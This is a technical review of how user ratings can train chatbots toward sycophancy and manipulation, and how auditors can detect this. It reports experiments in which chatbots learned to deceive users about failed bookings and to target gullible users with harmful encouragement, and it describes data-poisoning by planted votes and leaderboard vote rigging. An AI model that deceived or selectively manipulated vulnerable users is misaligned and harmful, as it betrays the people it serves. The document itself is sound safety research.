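Biased ratings need not produce an equally biased reward model. Part of the bias may come from differences between kinds of conversation. If people who talk about their relationships give a thumbs-up 88 per cent of the time whatever the answer, and programmers do so 78 per cent of the time, the raw ratings will favour relationship advice by ten percentage points. Reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt is unaffected by that difference, since it applies equally to every answer. The bias matters for training if users also prefer the harmful answer to the alternatives. Developers can dilute even that preference with other data, such as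 comparisons by trained annotators or examples written to follow a set of principles.

This does not make the ratings safe to use alone. The reward model in the test reflected Anthropic's wider training for honesty and harmlessness, so its results cannot be used to predict what a model trained only on thumbs ratings would favour. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, isolating the effect of the ratings would require comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them.

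### Regret and asking users again

When the classifiers found signs of actual harm to users' value judgements or actions, positivity rates were substantially below the baseline. The rate remained above the baseline when they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs.

The way the classifiers detect actual harm partly explains this split. A user who sends a message Claude drafted and then writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" is already expressing dissatisfaction, so a thumbs-down is unsurprising. The signs of a false belief include remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The low rate for value judgements is particularly uncertain because the team had no confirmed example to test that classifier on. The better evidence on actions suggests that people can approve of advice when they receive it but regret it after following it.

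Training on immediate ratings can reward a model for making users too optimistic, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS*. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. To test this, they built a simulated shop with three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the feedback. They scored the purchase separately: zero for buying nothing, minus one for a product that lacked what the customer needed, and otherwise a positive score that rose as the price got closer to that of the cheapest suitable option.

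When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate feedback from simulated customers, satisfaction rose steadily while the score for purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then let the simulated customers see the outcome of a purchase before giving feedback. A chatbot trained on this later feedback admitted that no television met the requirement, and both satisfaction and the purchase score improved during training. This chatbot also did better in a study with human participants. Shopping is an easy case, however, because someone can check whether a television has a feature, and no such check exists for a decision to leave a partner.

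A company with real users could ask them to rate conversations again instead of simulating the outcome. It could take a random sample of rated conversations, add extra ones that a classifier has flagged, and ask users a week or a month later whether they acted on the answer and how they would rate it now. The useful measure is how much ratings change in flagged conversations compared with unflagged ones. If approval fell from 85 to 60 per cent among flagged conversations but from 80 to 77 per cent among the others, the original ratings would be a poor basis for training on the flagged kind of advice. Keeping both ratings also lets the company see which answers users came to rate lower, which it couldn't learn from the later rating alone.

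Delayed rating has its own selection bias, because the people hurt most by the advice may have stopped using the product or may not want to discuss it. Delayed rating also does little to detect false beliefs. In the Claude study, most users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so they would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again. For factual claims, the company needs a check that doesn't depend on the user, such as a comparison with reliable sources.

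### How many conversations an auditor must read

An auditor without classifiers might simply read a random sample of conversations. If a harm occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability that a random sample of n contains at least one case is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Take severe potential for distorted beliefs, at 1 in 1,300. The probability that 1,000 conversations contain no case at all is (1 − 1/1,300)^1,000, or about 46 per cent. An auditor who read all thousand and found nothing would have learned very little. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, n must satisfy

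n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/1,300) ≈ 3,900

Severe potential harm to actions occurs in 1 in 6,000 conversations, so the number is about 18,000. Both figures hold only if the reader recognises every case, which is optimistic when a conversation may run to a hundred exchanges.

One case is also far too few to measure how users rate the harm. To estimate a positivity rate near 80 per cent to within 3 points, an auditor needs about 680 cases. If the harm occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, finding that many takes a random sample of nearly 900,000. For rare harms, auditors therefore need classifiers or samples drawn from the kinds of conversations where the harm is likely.

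Screening can reduce the number of conversations an auditor needs to read. Anthropic's classifiers found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs, all among the 110,233 that passed its screening. That is roughly 1 in 97, so a random sample of about 290 screened conversations would have a 95 per cent chance of containing one. Sampling from a single topic can reduce the number further if the behaviour is common in that topic. In a later study of people who asked Claude for guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of all such conversations but in 25 per cent of those about relationships, so a sample of 11 relationship conversations would have the same chance of containing a sycophantic one. Anthropic used the situations that most often produced sycophancy to create training examples, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often in relationship guidance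 as Opus 4.6.

A targeted sample overstates how common a harm is unless the auditor corrects for how they selected it. It also contains only what the screening model flagged, so the auditor should read some of the discarded conversations too. In Anthropic's test, Haiku discarded 78 per cent of the rated conversations, and it would most likely have discarded any that showed a kind of harm its instructions didn't describe.

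## Experiments in which a few users changed the model

Sharma and colleagues measured what Claude's users rewarded, but they did not train a model on the ratings. Other researchers have trained models on simulated feedback, and found that a small group of users can change a model's behaviour while barely affecting the averages for the whole dataset. In some experiments these are vulnerable users who reward answers that harm them, and in others they are dishonest users who vote to spread a false claim or promote a product.

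### Training on the reactions of vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the reactions of simulated users in four settings. In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drug use and wants approval for giving in to it. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error message. In the advice setting, the user is undecided about something risky, such as skipping medication. In the politics setting, the user asks for an opinion and hints at their own. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so none was repeated during training.

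A language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers would have preferred thumbs ratings, but the simulated users gave them too often. The researchers instead treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad, not preference pairs. Then they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process.

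At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling a chef who had once overdosed on heroin that taking a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. It also told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table, although the booking had failed. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only a minority, whom they call gameable, still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, like those a commercial product's memory feature might provide. Gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others implied independence. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage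 harmful behaviour in them and behaved normally with everyone else. In one comparison, a man confesses to shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered him help with the causes of his anger when his profile implied independence, but told him that his wife needed to be more submissive when it implied he was gullible.

An example with invented numbers shows why average ratings would not reveal this. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and careful advice a 4, while the others give encouragement a 3 and careful advice an 8. With 2 per cent gameable users, the average ratings are:

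careful with everyone: 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92

encouraging only gameable users: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02

The average score rises by a tenth of a point, but the advice to one user in fifty has changed from careful to harmful. The model can still learn this difference, because training rewards each answer separately.

A group's share of the feedback can also be much larger than its share of the users. Only 6.25 per cent of conversations (one in sixteen) counted as a thumbs-up. If every conversation with the gameable 2 per cent of users had counted as one, those users would have supplied 32 per cent of the thumbs-up (2 / 6.25). An auditor should therefore calculate each group's share of the ratings as well as its share of the users.

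### How the chatbot recognised them

The word "gullible" in a profile is an obvious clue, so Williams and colleagues tried others, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made the chatbot more careful at first. An auditor who checks only groups that seem vulnerable, such as people in distress, could miss a pattern like this.

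In another version, gameable and other users began with identical situations, and the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. So users who had never rewarded harmful advice also received it when the chatbot mistook them for gameable ones. These figures are probably somewhat low. The model that judged harm often overlooked milder cases, such as encouragement to overeat, unless it was told that the user was gullible, and the researchers estimate that it could have flagged at most about 85 per cent of conversations.

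### Filtering and added safety training

The team first tried adding public safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. The team then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably across the four settings.

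In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes after filtering, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. When someone wanted a film festival pass, it suggested that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. In his talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since the users' ratings still reward manipulation after the filter has removed one form of it. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. An auditor therefore has to test a model trained on the filtered data, because the data can look clean even when the filter hasn't worked.

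Standard tests would not have caught the problem either. The conference version of the study, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), reports scores on a public sycophancy test, which measures how far a user's stated opinion sways a model's answers to quiz questions. Lower scores are better. The chatbot scored 0.14 before training and 0.21 after training on therapy users who all rewarded harm. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harm, it scored 0.13, slightly better than before training. When all users rewarded harm but safety data was added to the training, the chatbot scored 0.06 and still encouraged harm.

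Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot to write down its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users can show

These simulations show how a given pattern of feedback changes a model, but not how many real people give such feedback, because the researchers wrote the users' preferences themselves. Some settings were also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices in the advice setting turned out well. Williams and colleagues reply that the exact share of gameable users matters little if 2 per cent is enough. But the test with 2 per cent used profiles that made those users easy to identify, and the tests with subtler clues used an even split of gameable and other users. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model could find such a small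 group from subtle clues alone.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model cannot see what each user wants. They trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 per cent. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was to blame. Readers had blamed the poster in half of them. Before training, the chatbot found no fault with about 34 per cent of the blamed posters. Each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users raised that figure by three to four percentage points.

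The chatbot had lowered its standard for everyone, including people who asked it to tell them if they were in the wrong. Its approval rate for blamed posters rose by 11 points among those who made this request and by 13 points among those who didn't. It could still distinguish blamed posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it approved of both more often. When the training conversations stated each user's goal, the chatbot instead cleared people seeking validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest.

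An auditor needs a different check for each of these outcomes. Comparing groups of users will reveal targeting. If the model has become more lenient with everyone, the groups may still look alike, so the auditor has to compare the model with its earlier version. Group size also matters differently for each outcome. If the effect that Zhang and colleagues measured stays proportional to the share of users with hidden wishes when that share is small, 2 per cent of such users would raise approval of blamed posters by less than one point. A minority that small is more dangerous when the model can distinguish its members from other users.

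Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users, so nobody has yet measured either effect in a product with real users. Researchers have begun to compare how finished models treat vulnerable customers compared with others. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how often 15 models pushed customers under five conditions. Gemini-3-Flash's rate ranged from 16.1 to 95.3 per cent, while GPT-6.1-sol's never exceeded 2.1 per cent. Tests of finished models can't show that user feedback caused this behaviour, but they show that it varies enough between models to be worth measuring.

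### Votes that plant a false claim

Dishonest users have less control over the data than someone inside the company, because they cannot write the model's answers. But they can write a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and give a thumbs-up only when it picks the false one. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such votes could teach a model a falsehood. The researchers trained a small model, Zephyr-7B, on 1,800 ordinary votes and 200 planted ones about an invented animal, the "wag".

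Before training, the model chose the false statement about wags in 5 per cent of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51 per cent, or in 65 per cent when the planted prompts had also contained the question "What is a Wag?". Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

In a similar experiment with false financial headlines, 100 planted votes had a statistically significant effect. Even with 10,000 ordinary votes added, the model chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent with no planted votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that planted votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and so do not cancel them out. On this account, the number of planted votes matters more than their share of the dataset. An auditor who read 100 random records from the combined dataset would have a 37 per cent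 chance of seeing no planted votes.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With as many as 2,000 planted votes among 5,000, its answers about wags and the financial news still reflected its earlier training. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave planted answers 16 per cent of the time. Insecure programming was an exception. After training on 200 planted votes among 2,000, the model switched off a security check in 60 per cent of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks. It could already write code this way, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. An audit should therefore look for votes that favour bad behaviour the model can already produce, as well as votes for new falsehoods.

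The training method may matter too. When direct preference optimization replaced KTO, the reported effect was 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open ones. This is far smaller than the main result, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They also used small open models and took their ordinary votes from a public dataset, so we don't know how many votes it would take to influence a commercial chatbot with whatever safeguards its maker uses.

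### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Votes can also distort the rankings that people use to choose between models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, so the attacks did not affect the real ranking.

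Voting for a favoured model whenever it appears is slow, because any one model takes part in only about 1 per cent of comparisons. Gaining a single place this way can take more than 10,000 votes. But the ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which fits all the scores together, so a vote against the model one place ahead can help the favourite even when the favourite isn't in the comparison. An attacker who can recognise models by their answers can use almost every vote, and Min and colleagues report that hundreds of votes are then enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, models rose by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the favourite. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and more realistic limits on what the attacker knew, the average gain was three to five places.

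The team also tested three defences. One suspended accounts that cast the same kind of vote many times in a row. It removed 80 per cent of the gain from a crude attack that always abstained when the favourite was absent, even when suspension required 100 identical votes. Another compared each account's votes with those of normal users. It worked against some attacks, but an attacker who cast about a fifth of their votes honestly could reduce the detection rate to 20 per cent and keep most of the gain.

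Someone with many accounts can weaken both of these defences, since each account casts only a few votes. The third defence therefore ignored accounts and discarded individual votes for a model that was unlikely to win, judging by past results. Even against a strict version, the more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places. This defence would also discard honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer, or for one that had recently improved.

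### Telling trolls from helpful users

Meta worked on dishonest feedback before ChatGPT came out. In August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that it intended to keep training on conversations with users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), paid reviewers judged 31 per cent of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those poor messages to be rude or inappropriate.

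In a test by Ju and colleagues, a model learned to recognise unsafe messages from labels provided by simulated users. Half the users were helpful, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. To find bad labels, the researchers trained a model on part of the data, had it predict the labels in the rest, and noted where the users disagreed with it. They could then remove suspicious labels, users who disagreed too often, or both.

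| Method | Errors after training |
| --- | --- |
| Helpful users only | 4% |
| Trolls included, no filtering | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% |
| Remove both | 12% |
| Remove every wrong label, with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Removing whole users worked less well than removing labels, because the trolls had labelled some messages correctly. A gentler method gives each label a score that depends partly on the user's other labels:

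trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the model's agreement with this label, g is its average agreement with the user's other labels, and α is the weight given to f. Suppose two users each give a doubtful label with f = 0.5, and α = 0.5. If the model usually agrees with the first user (g = 0.9), that user's label scores 0.70. If it seldom agrees with the second (g = 0.2), the second user's label scores 0.35, and a cut-off of 0.5 would remove it. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a version of this method found poor-quality messages better than judging each one alone. The chatbot's technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), says that Meta planned to use such user-based methods to filter data for further training.

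These methods failed against trolls who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21 per cent without filtering and between 28 and 38 per cent with the user-based methods. One likely reason is that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. Planted votes about an obscure subject pose the same difficulty, because if nobody else votes on wags, no votes conflict with the attacker's.

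Users who disagree with the majority may still be honest. A nurse who gives a thumbs-down to medical answers that most users like may be the only person in the dataset who can see the mistake. A company that removes every unusual voter will lose some of its best feedback along with the trolls' votes. It should check a sample of the votes it plans to remove and keep those it can confirm are correct.

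### Checks by group and by account

Breaking results down by user group is the most direct way to find targeted harm. Suppose two models each handle 100,000 conversations, 2,000 of them with vulnerable users.

| | Harmful answers to other users | Harmful answers to vulnerable users | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 980 of 98,000 (1%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 1% |
| Model B | 0 of 98,000 (0%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1% |

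The two models would look equally safe in a report that gave only the overall rate. In feedback data, an overall positivity rate can likewise hide a small group's approval of harmful answers among sensible ratings from most users. An auditor should therefore calculate the positivity rate of harmful answers separately for each group.

Choosing the groups is harder, because a model may use a trait nobody thought to check, as the experiment with favourite colours shows. Age, language and topic are easy starting points. Auditors can also collect the harmful answers and look for anything that the users who received them have in common.

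A more controlled method is to send the model the same message with different user profiles and compare the answers, as Williams and colleagues did with the angry chef. To find out how the feedback would change the model, the company can run this comparison on a small trial model before and after training it on the feedback. A model that has become too lenient with everyone will treat all the profiles alike, so comparing profiles would miss this change. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest adding cases in which the user is clearly at fault and asks for honesty.

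The company can limit the influence of dishonest users by capping how much any account counts. The cap should be a number of votes, not a percentage. In a dataset of one million votes, a cap of 0.1 per cent allows an account 1,000 votes, ten times as many as Hillel and colleagues needed for an effect with false headlines. With a cap of five votes, an attacker would need 20 accounts to plant 100. The company can still use all the votes of its most active users by reducing the weight of each one. For example, it can give each vote from an account with 50 votes a weight of 0.1, so that together they count as five.

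Because an attacker can open more accounts, the auditor should also look for groups of votes that resemble each other:

- **Near-duplicate prompts.** Planted prompts concern the same claim and so tend to be similar. Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of theirs without weakening the effect, so the search should compare meaning as well as exact text.
- **Answers dictated by the prompt.** If the user supplied the words that the model repeated, a thumbs-up tells the company little about the quality of the answer. Translation and proofreading requests look similar, so someone should review these votes before removing them.
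- **Bursts of votes.** A subject that normally gets three votes a day and suddenly gets 100 deserves a look. A news event can have the same effect, but it usually brings many established accounts with different questions. A patient attacker can avoid a burst, so the auditor should also count votes on each claim over several months.

If the company finds a suspicious group of votes, it can train the trial model with and without those votes and ask both versions about the claim involved. It should use open questions as well as two-option ones, because the wag experiment gave very different results for the two.

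### Linking votes to accounts without exposing users

Caps and trust scores work only if the company knows which votes came from the same account. Checks on vulnerable users may also require sensitive information, such as whether someone has an addiction. But to protect users' privacy, a company should remove names and account numbers from feedback data and keep as little personal information as it can. Removing all identifiers makes the dataset safer if it leaks, but it also makes one person's 100 votes look like votes from 100 people.

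Removing personal information can also make the trained model safer. Carroll argues that anything a model knows about particular users lets it exploit their weaknesses. Leaving user profiles out of the training data would make targeting harder but not impossible, since the chatbot in the experiment with identical openings learned to tell users apart by their replies. The model might also become more lenient with everyone, as it did when Zhang and colleagues hid the users' goals.

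The company can use account information to audit votes without keeping it for training. It can replace each account number with a random code, use the codes to apply caps and search for suspicious groups, and save only the resulting weight for each vote. It then deletes the codes before training. But if it later discovers a dishonest account, it can no longer find and remove that account's votes.

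Keeping the codes for a limited time reduces this problem but weakens the cap on votes. If every account gets a new code each month, a cap of five votes per code allows the same person 60 votes a year. A longer period makes the cap more effective but leaves the company with a longer record of what each person asked and how they reacted. Codes do not make that record anonymous, because people often mention their names, employers or illnesses in the conversations.

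Breaking results down by group carries a similar risk. If only 12 users mention a rare illness, publishing their ratings as a separate group could expose them. Companies often avoid this by setting a minimum group size, but that hides the small groups these checks are meant to protect. For such groups, the company can test the trial model with invented profiles, which require no real users' personal data.

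## Testing for sycophancy in the reward before the model is trained

A developer can test the effect of feedback with less compute than training a trial model takes, using only the starting model and the reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rewards earned by the starting model's answers determine whether training will make a behaviour more common. A developer can therefore sample answers from the starting model, score them with the reward model, and predict the direction of the change before training.

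### When training amplifies a behaviour

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually balances two aims. It raises the reward, and it keeps the new model close to the starting one, because a model that moves too far can find nonsense that happens to score well. The strength of optimization, β, sets the balance: a larger β lets the model move further in exchange for more reward. (Many papers use β for the weight on staying close, which is the inverse.) The best compromise has a known form:

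new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of e^(β × r) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. An answer becomes more likely if its e^(β × r) is greater than Z.

Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. The old rate of the behaviour is the average of g, and the new rate is the average of g × e^(β × r) divided by Z. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

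new rate − old rate = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, training increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentially weighted reward among the starting model's answers.

For weak optimization the condition becomes simpler. When β is small, e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r and Z is close to 1, so

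new rate − old rate ≈ β × Cov(g, r) = β × p × (1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

where p is the old rate, r₁ is the average reward of answers that show the behaviour, and r₀ is the average reward of answers that do not. The difference r₁ − r₀ is the reward tilt. If it is positive, weak optimization makes the behaviour more common, and if it is negative, less common.

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model is equally likely to agree with a false belief or correct it (p = 0.5). A model accurate enough to correct the belief every time has p = 0, so training has no agreeing answers to reinforce, whatever the reward.

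### A worked example

Suppose a user believes that unused muscle turns into fat. The starting model agrees in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70 per cent. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0.5, so the tilt is 0.5.

| | Strength β = 1 | Strength β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing: 0.30 × e^(β × 1) | 0.30 × 2.7183 = 0.8155 | 0.30 × 54.60 = 16.38 |
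| Correcting: 0.70 × e^(β × 0.5) | 0.70 × 1.6487 = 1.1541 | 0.70 × 7.389 = 5.17 |
| Sum (Z) | 1.9696 | 21.55 |
| New rate of agreement | 0.8155 / 1.9696 = 41% | 16.38 / 21.55 = 76% |

The approximation for weak optimization gives 40.5 per cent at strength 1, which is nearly right, and 72 per cent at strength 4, which is too low. If the model had agreed in only 1 per cent of its answers at the start, it would have agreed in 7 per cent at strength 4.

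In this example all agreeing answers earn the same reward, but when rewards vary, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change as optimization gets stronger. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while 95 per cent of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 5 per cent earn 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.15, so the tilt is strongly negative. At strength 1, agreement falls from 30 to 24 per cent. At strength 2 it rises to 55 per cent, because the weight of each high-scoring answer has grown from about 20 to about 403. An auditor should therefore calculate the exponential weights at several strengths as well as the average tilt.

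Rare answers are also easy to miss. If they make up 1 per cent of agreeing answers, a sample of 64 has a 53 per cent chance of containing none. The theorem describes perfect optimization, whereas real training stops early and uses a model of limited capacity. The test is better at predicting whether a behaviour will grow than how much it will grow.

### Tracing the tilt to the votes

Shapira and colleagues show that a positive tilt comes from the votes on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score equals the log-odds of the vote, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of people who choose the agreeing answer. If the votes fit the formula, the tilt is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs.

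Counting which side wins more often can give the wrong sign. Suppose the starting model has one way of correcting the user and ten equally likely ways of agreeing, and 100 people vote on each of the ten pairs. In nine pairs, 60 people choose the correction. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so charming that 99 people choose it. Corrections have won nine pairs out of ten and 541 votes out of 1,000. But the log-odds of agreement are ln(40/60) = −0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and ln(99/1) = 4.60 in the tenth, so the tilt is

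(9 × (−0.41) + 4.60) / 10 = +0.09

The reward model learns to favour agreement on average, although most votes went to corrections. If the model agreed in 30 per cent of its answers before training, optimization at strength 1 would raise that to 82 per cent, with the charming answer alone making up 77 per cent of all answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that the opposite can also happen, with raters choosing agreement in nearly every comparison and still producing a reward that favours correction on average.

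Log-odds are hard to calculate from real feedback because most datasets contain one vote per pair, and a single vote gives infinite log-odds. *Community Alignment*, a dataset of votes from five countries, is unusual because it has 2,582 prompts that were each rated by at least ten people, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Even ten votes give infinite log-odds if they are unanimous. A reward model avoids this problem by combining votes on similar pairs.

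People's votes can also be inconsistent, for example if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such votes exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log-odds is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.07. The auditor therefore has to measure the tilt on the reward model that will be used in training, although the votes can help explain it.

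### When the person who asks also rates the answer

People might vote for an answer that agrees with the user out of kindness, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake and think the answer is true. Shapira and colleagues argue that if the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it.

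User feedback nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks a chatbot to confirm that muscle turns into fat will probably prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects them. A randomly chosen stranger might know the claim is false. A controlled test would show both groups the same prompts and answers, then compare how often each group prefers the answer that agrees with the prompt's writer.

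Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer in three datasets validated the user's claims. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

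| Dataset | Who voted | All claims | Invalid claims about morals and relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The high figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where visitors rate answers to their own questions, fits the conjecture. But Community Alignment is an imperfect comparison because its participants wrote some of the prompts themselves, about things that mattered to them, and others were written in advance (*PLURAL*, 2026). The datasets also cover different subjects, and their raters received different instructions. Comparing the two kinds of prompt within Community Alignment would be more informative.

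Much of the preference for validation in these datasets is harmless because the user was right. For valid factual claims, the difference was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the differences shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They point out that a reward model could still learn from the harmless cases to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong, but they did not train a model to test this. An auditor can check for this by testing the reward model on prompts that contain false beliefs.

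### The test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues ran such a test using questions from public quizzes. They turned the questions into prompts in which a mistaken user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. The team scored all 128 answers with small public reward models, which had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

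On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. It was similar for all the reward models, so the larger ones were no safer. Because the reward favoured correction on most prompts, an average over all prompts could have hidden the problem.

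The team then checked whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different model answer them, and applied best-of-N selection, the method Anthropic used to test Claude's reward model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. Because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, this mainly shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The team also found that the second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the theory, but one pair of models is not enough to show that the tilt was the cause.

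The instructions may have distorted the measurement. A model told to support the user may also write in a warmer and more confident style, and a reward model may favour that style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. Some of the prompts were also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief for the model to agree with.

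A company can measure how user feedback changes the tilt by training one reward model with the feedback and one without it, then comparing their tilts on the same answers. If the company combines several signals in a weighted average, the total tilt is the weighted average of their tilts. For example, a thumbs signal with a tilt of +0.4 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.08, while a main signal with a tilt of −0.2 and a weight of 0.8 subtracts 0.16, so the total tilt is −0.08.

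### A penalty for agreement

If the tilt is positive, the developer can correct the reward without throwing away the feedback. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among corrections. If the result is negative, training would not have increased agreement, and the penalty is zero. In the muscle example at strength 4, λ = (1/4) × ln(54.60 / 7.389) = 0.5. Agreeing answers then earn 0.5, the same as corrections, and the model still agrees 30 per cent of the time after training.

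The penalty prevents training from amplifying sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy already in the starting model. Its advantage is that, of all the models no more sycophantic than the starting one, it produces the one closest to what training would have produced without the penalty. It does not change how the reward ranks corrections against each other, so the model can still learn from the feedback which corrections are clear or polite.

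Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. The single penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

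Either version needs a detector that recognises both a false belief in the prompt and an endorsement of it in the answer. If the detector mistakes true beliefs for false ones, the penalty trains the model to contradict users who are right. The grader built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 answers, and all 24 of its errors were false alarms. But when they gave the same grading instructions to three language models, one flagged 42 per cent of answers as inappropriate agreement and another flagged 31 per cent. Detection is difficult partly because people disagree about what counts as endorsement. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), human labellers agreed with one another only 75.2 per cent of the time, while a GPT-4o judge matched their majority 81.5 per cent of the time.

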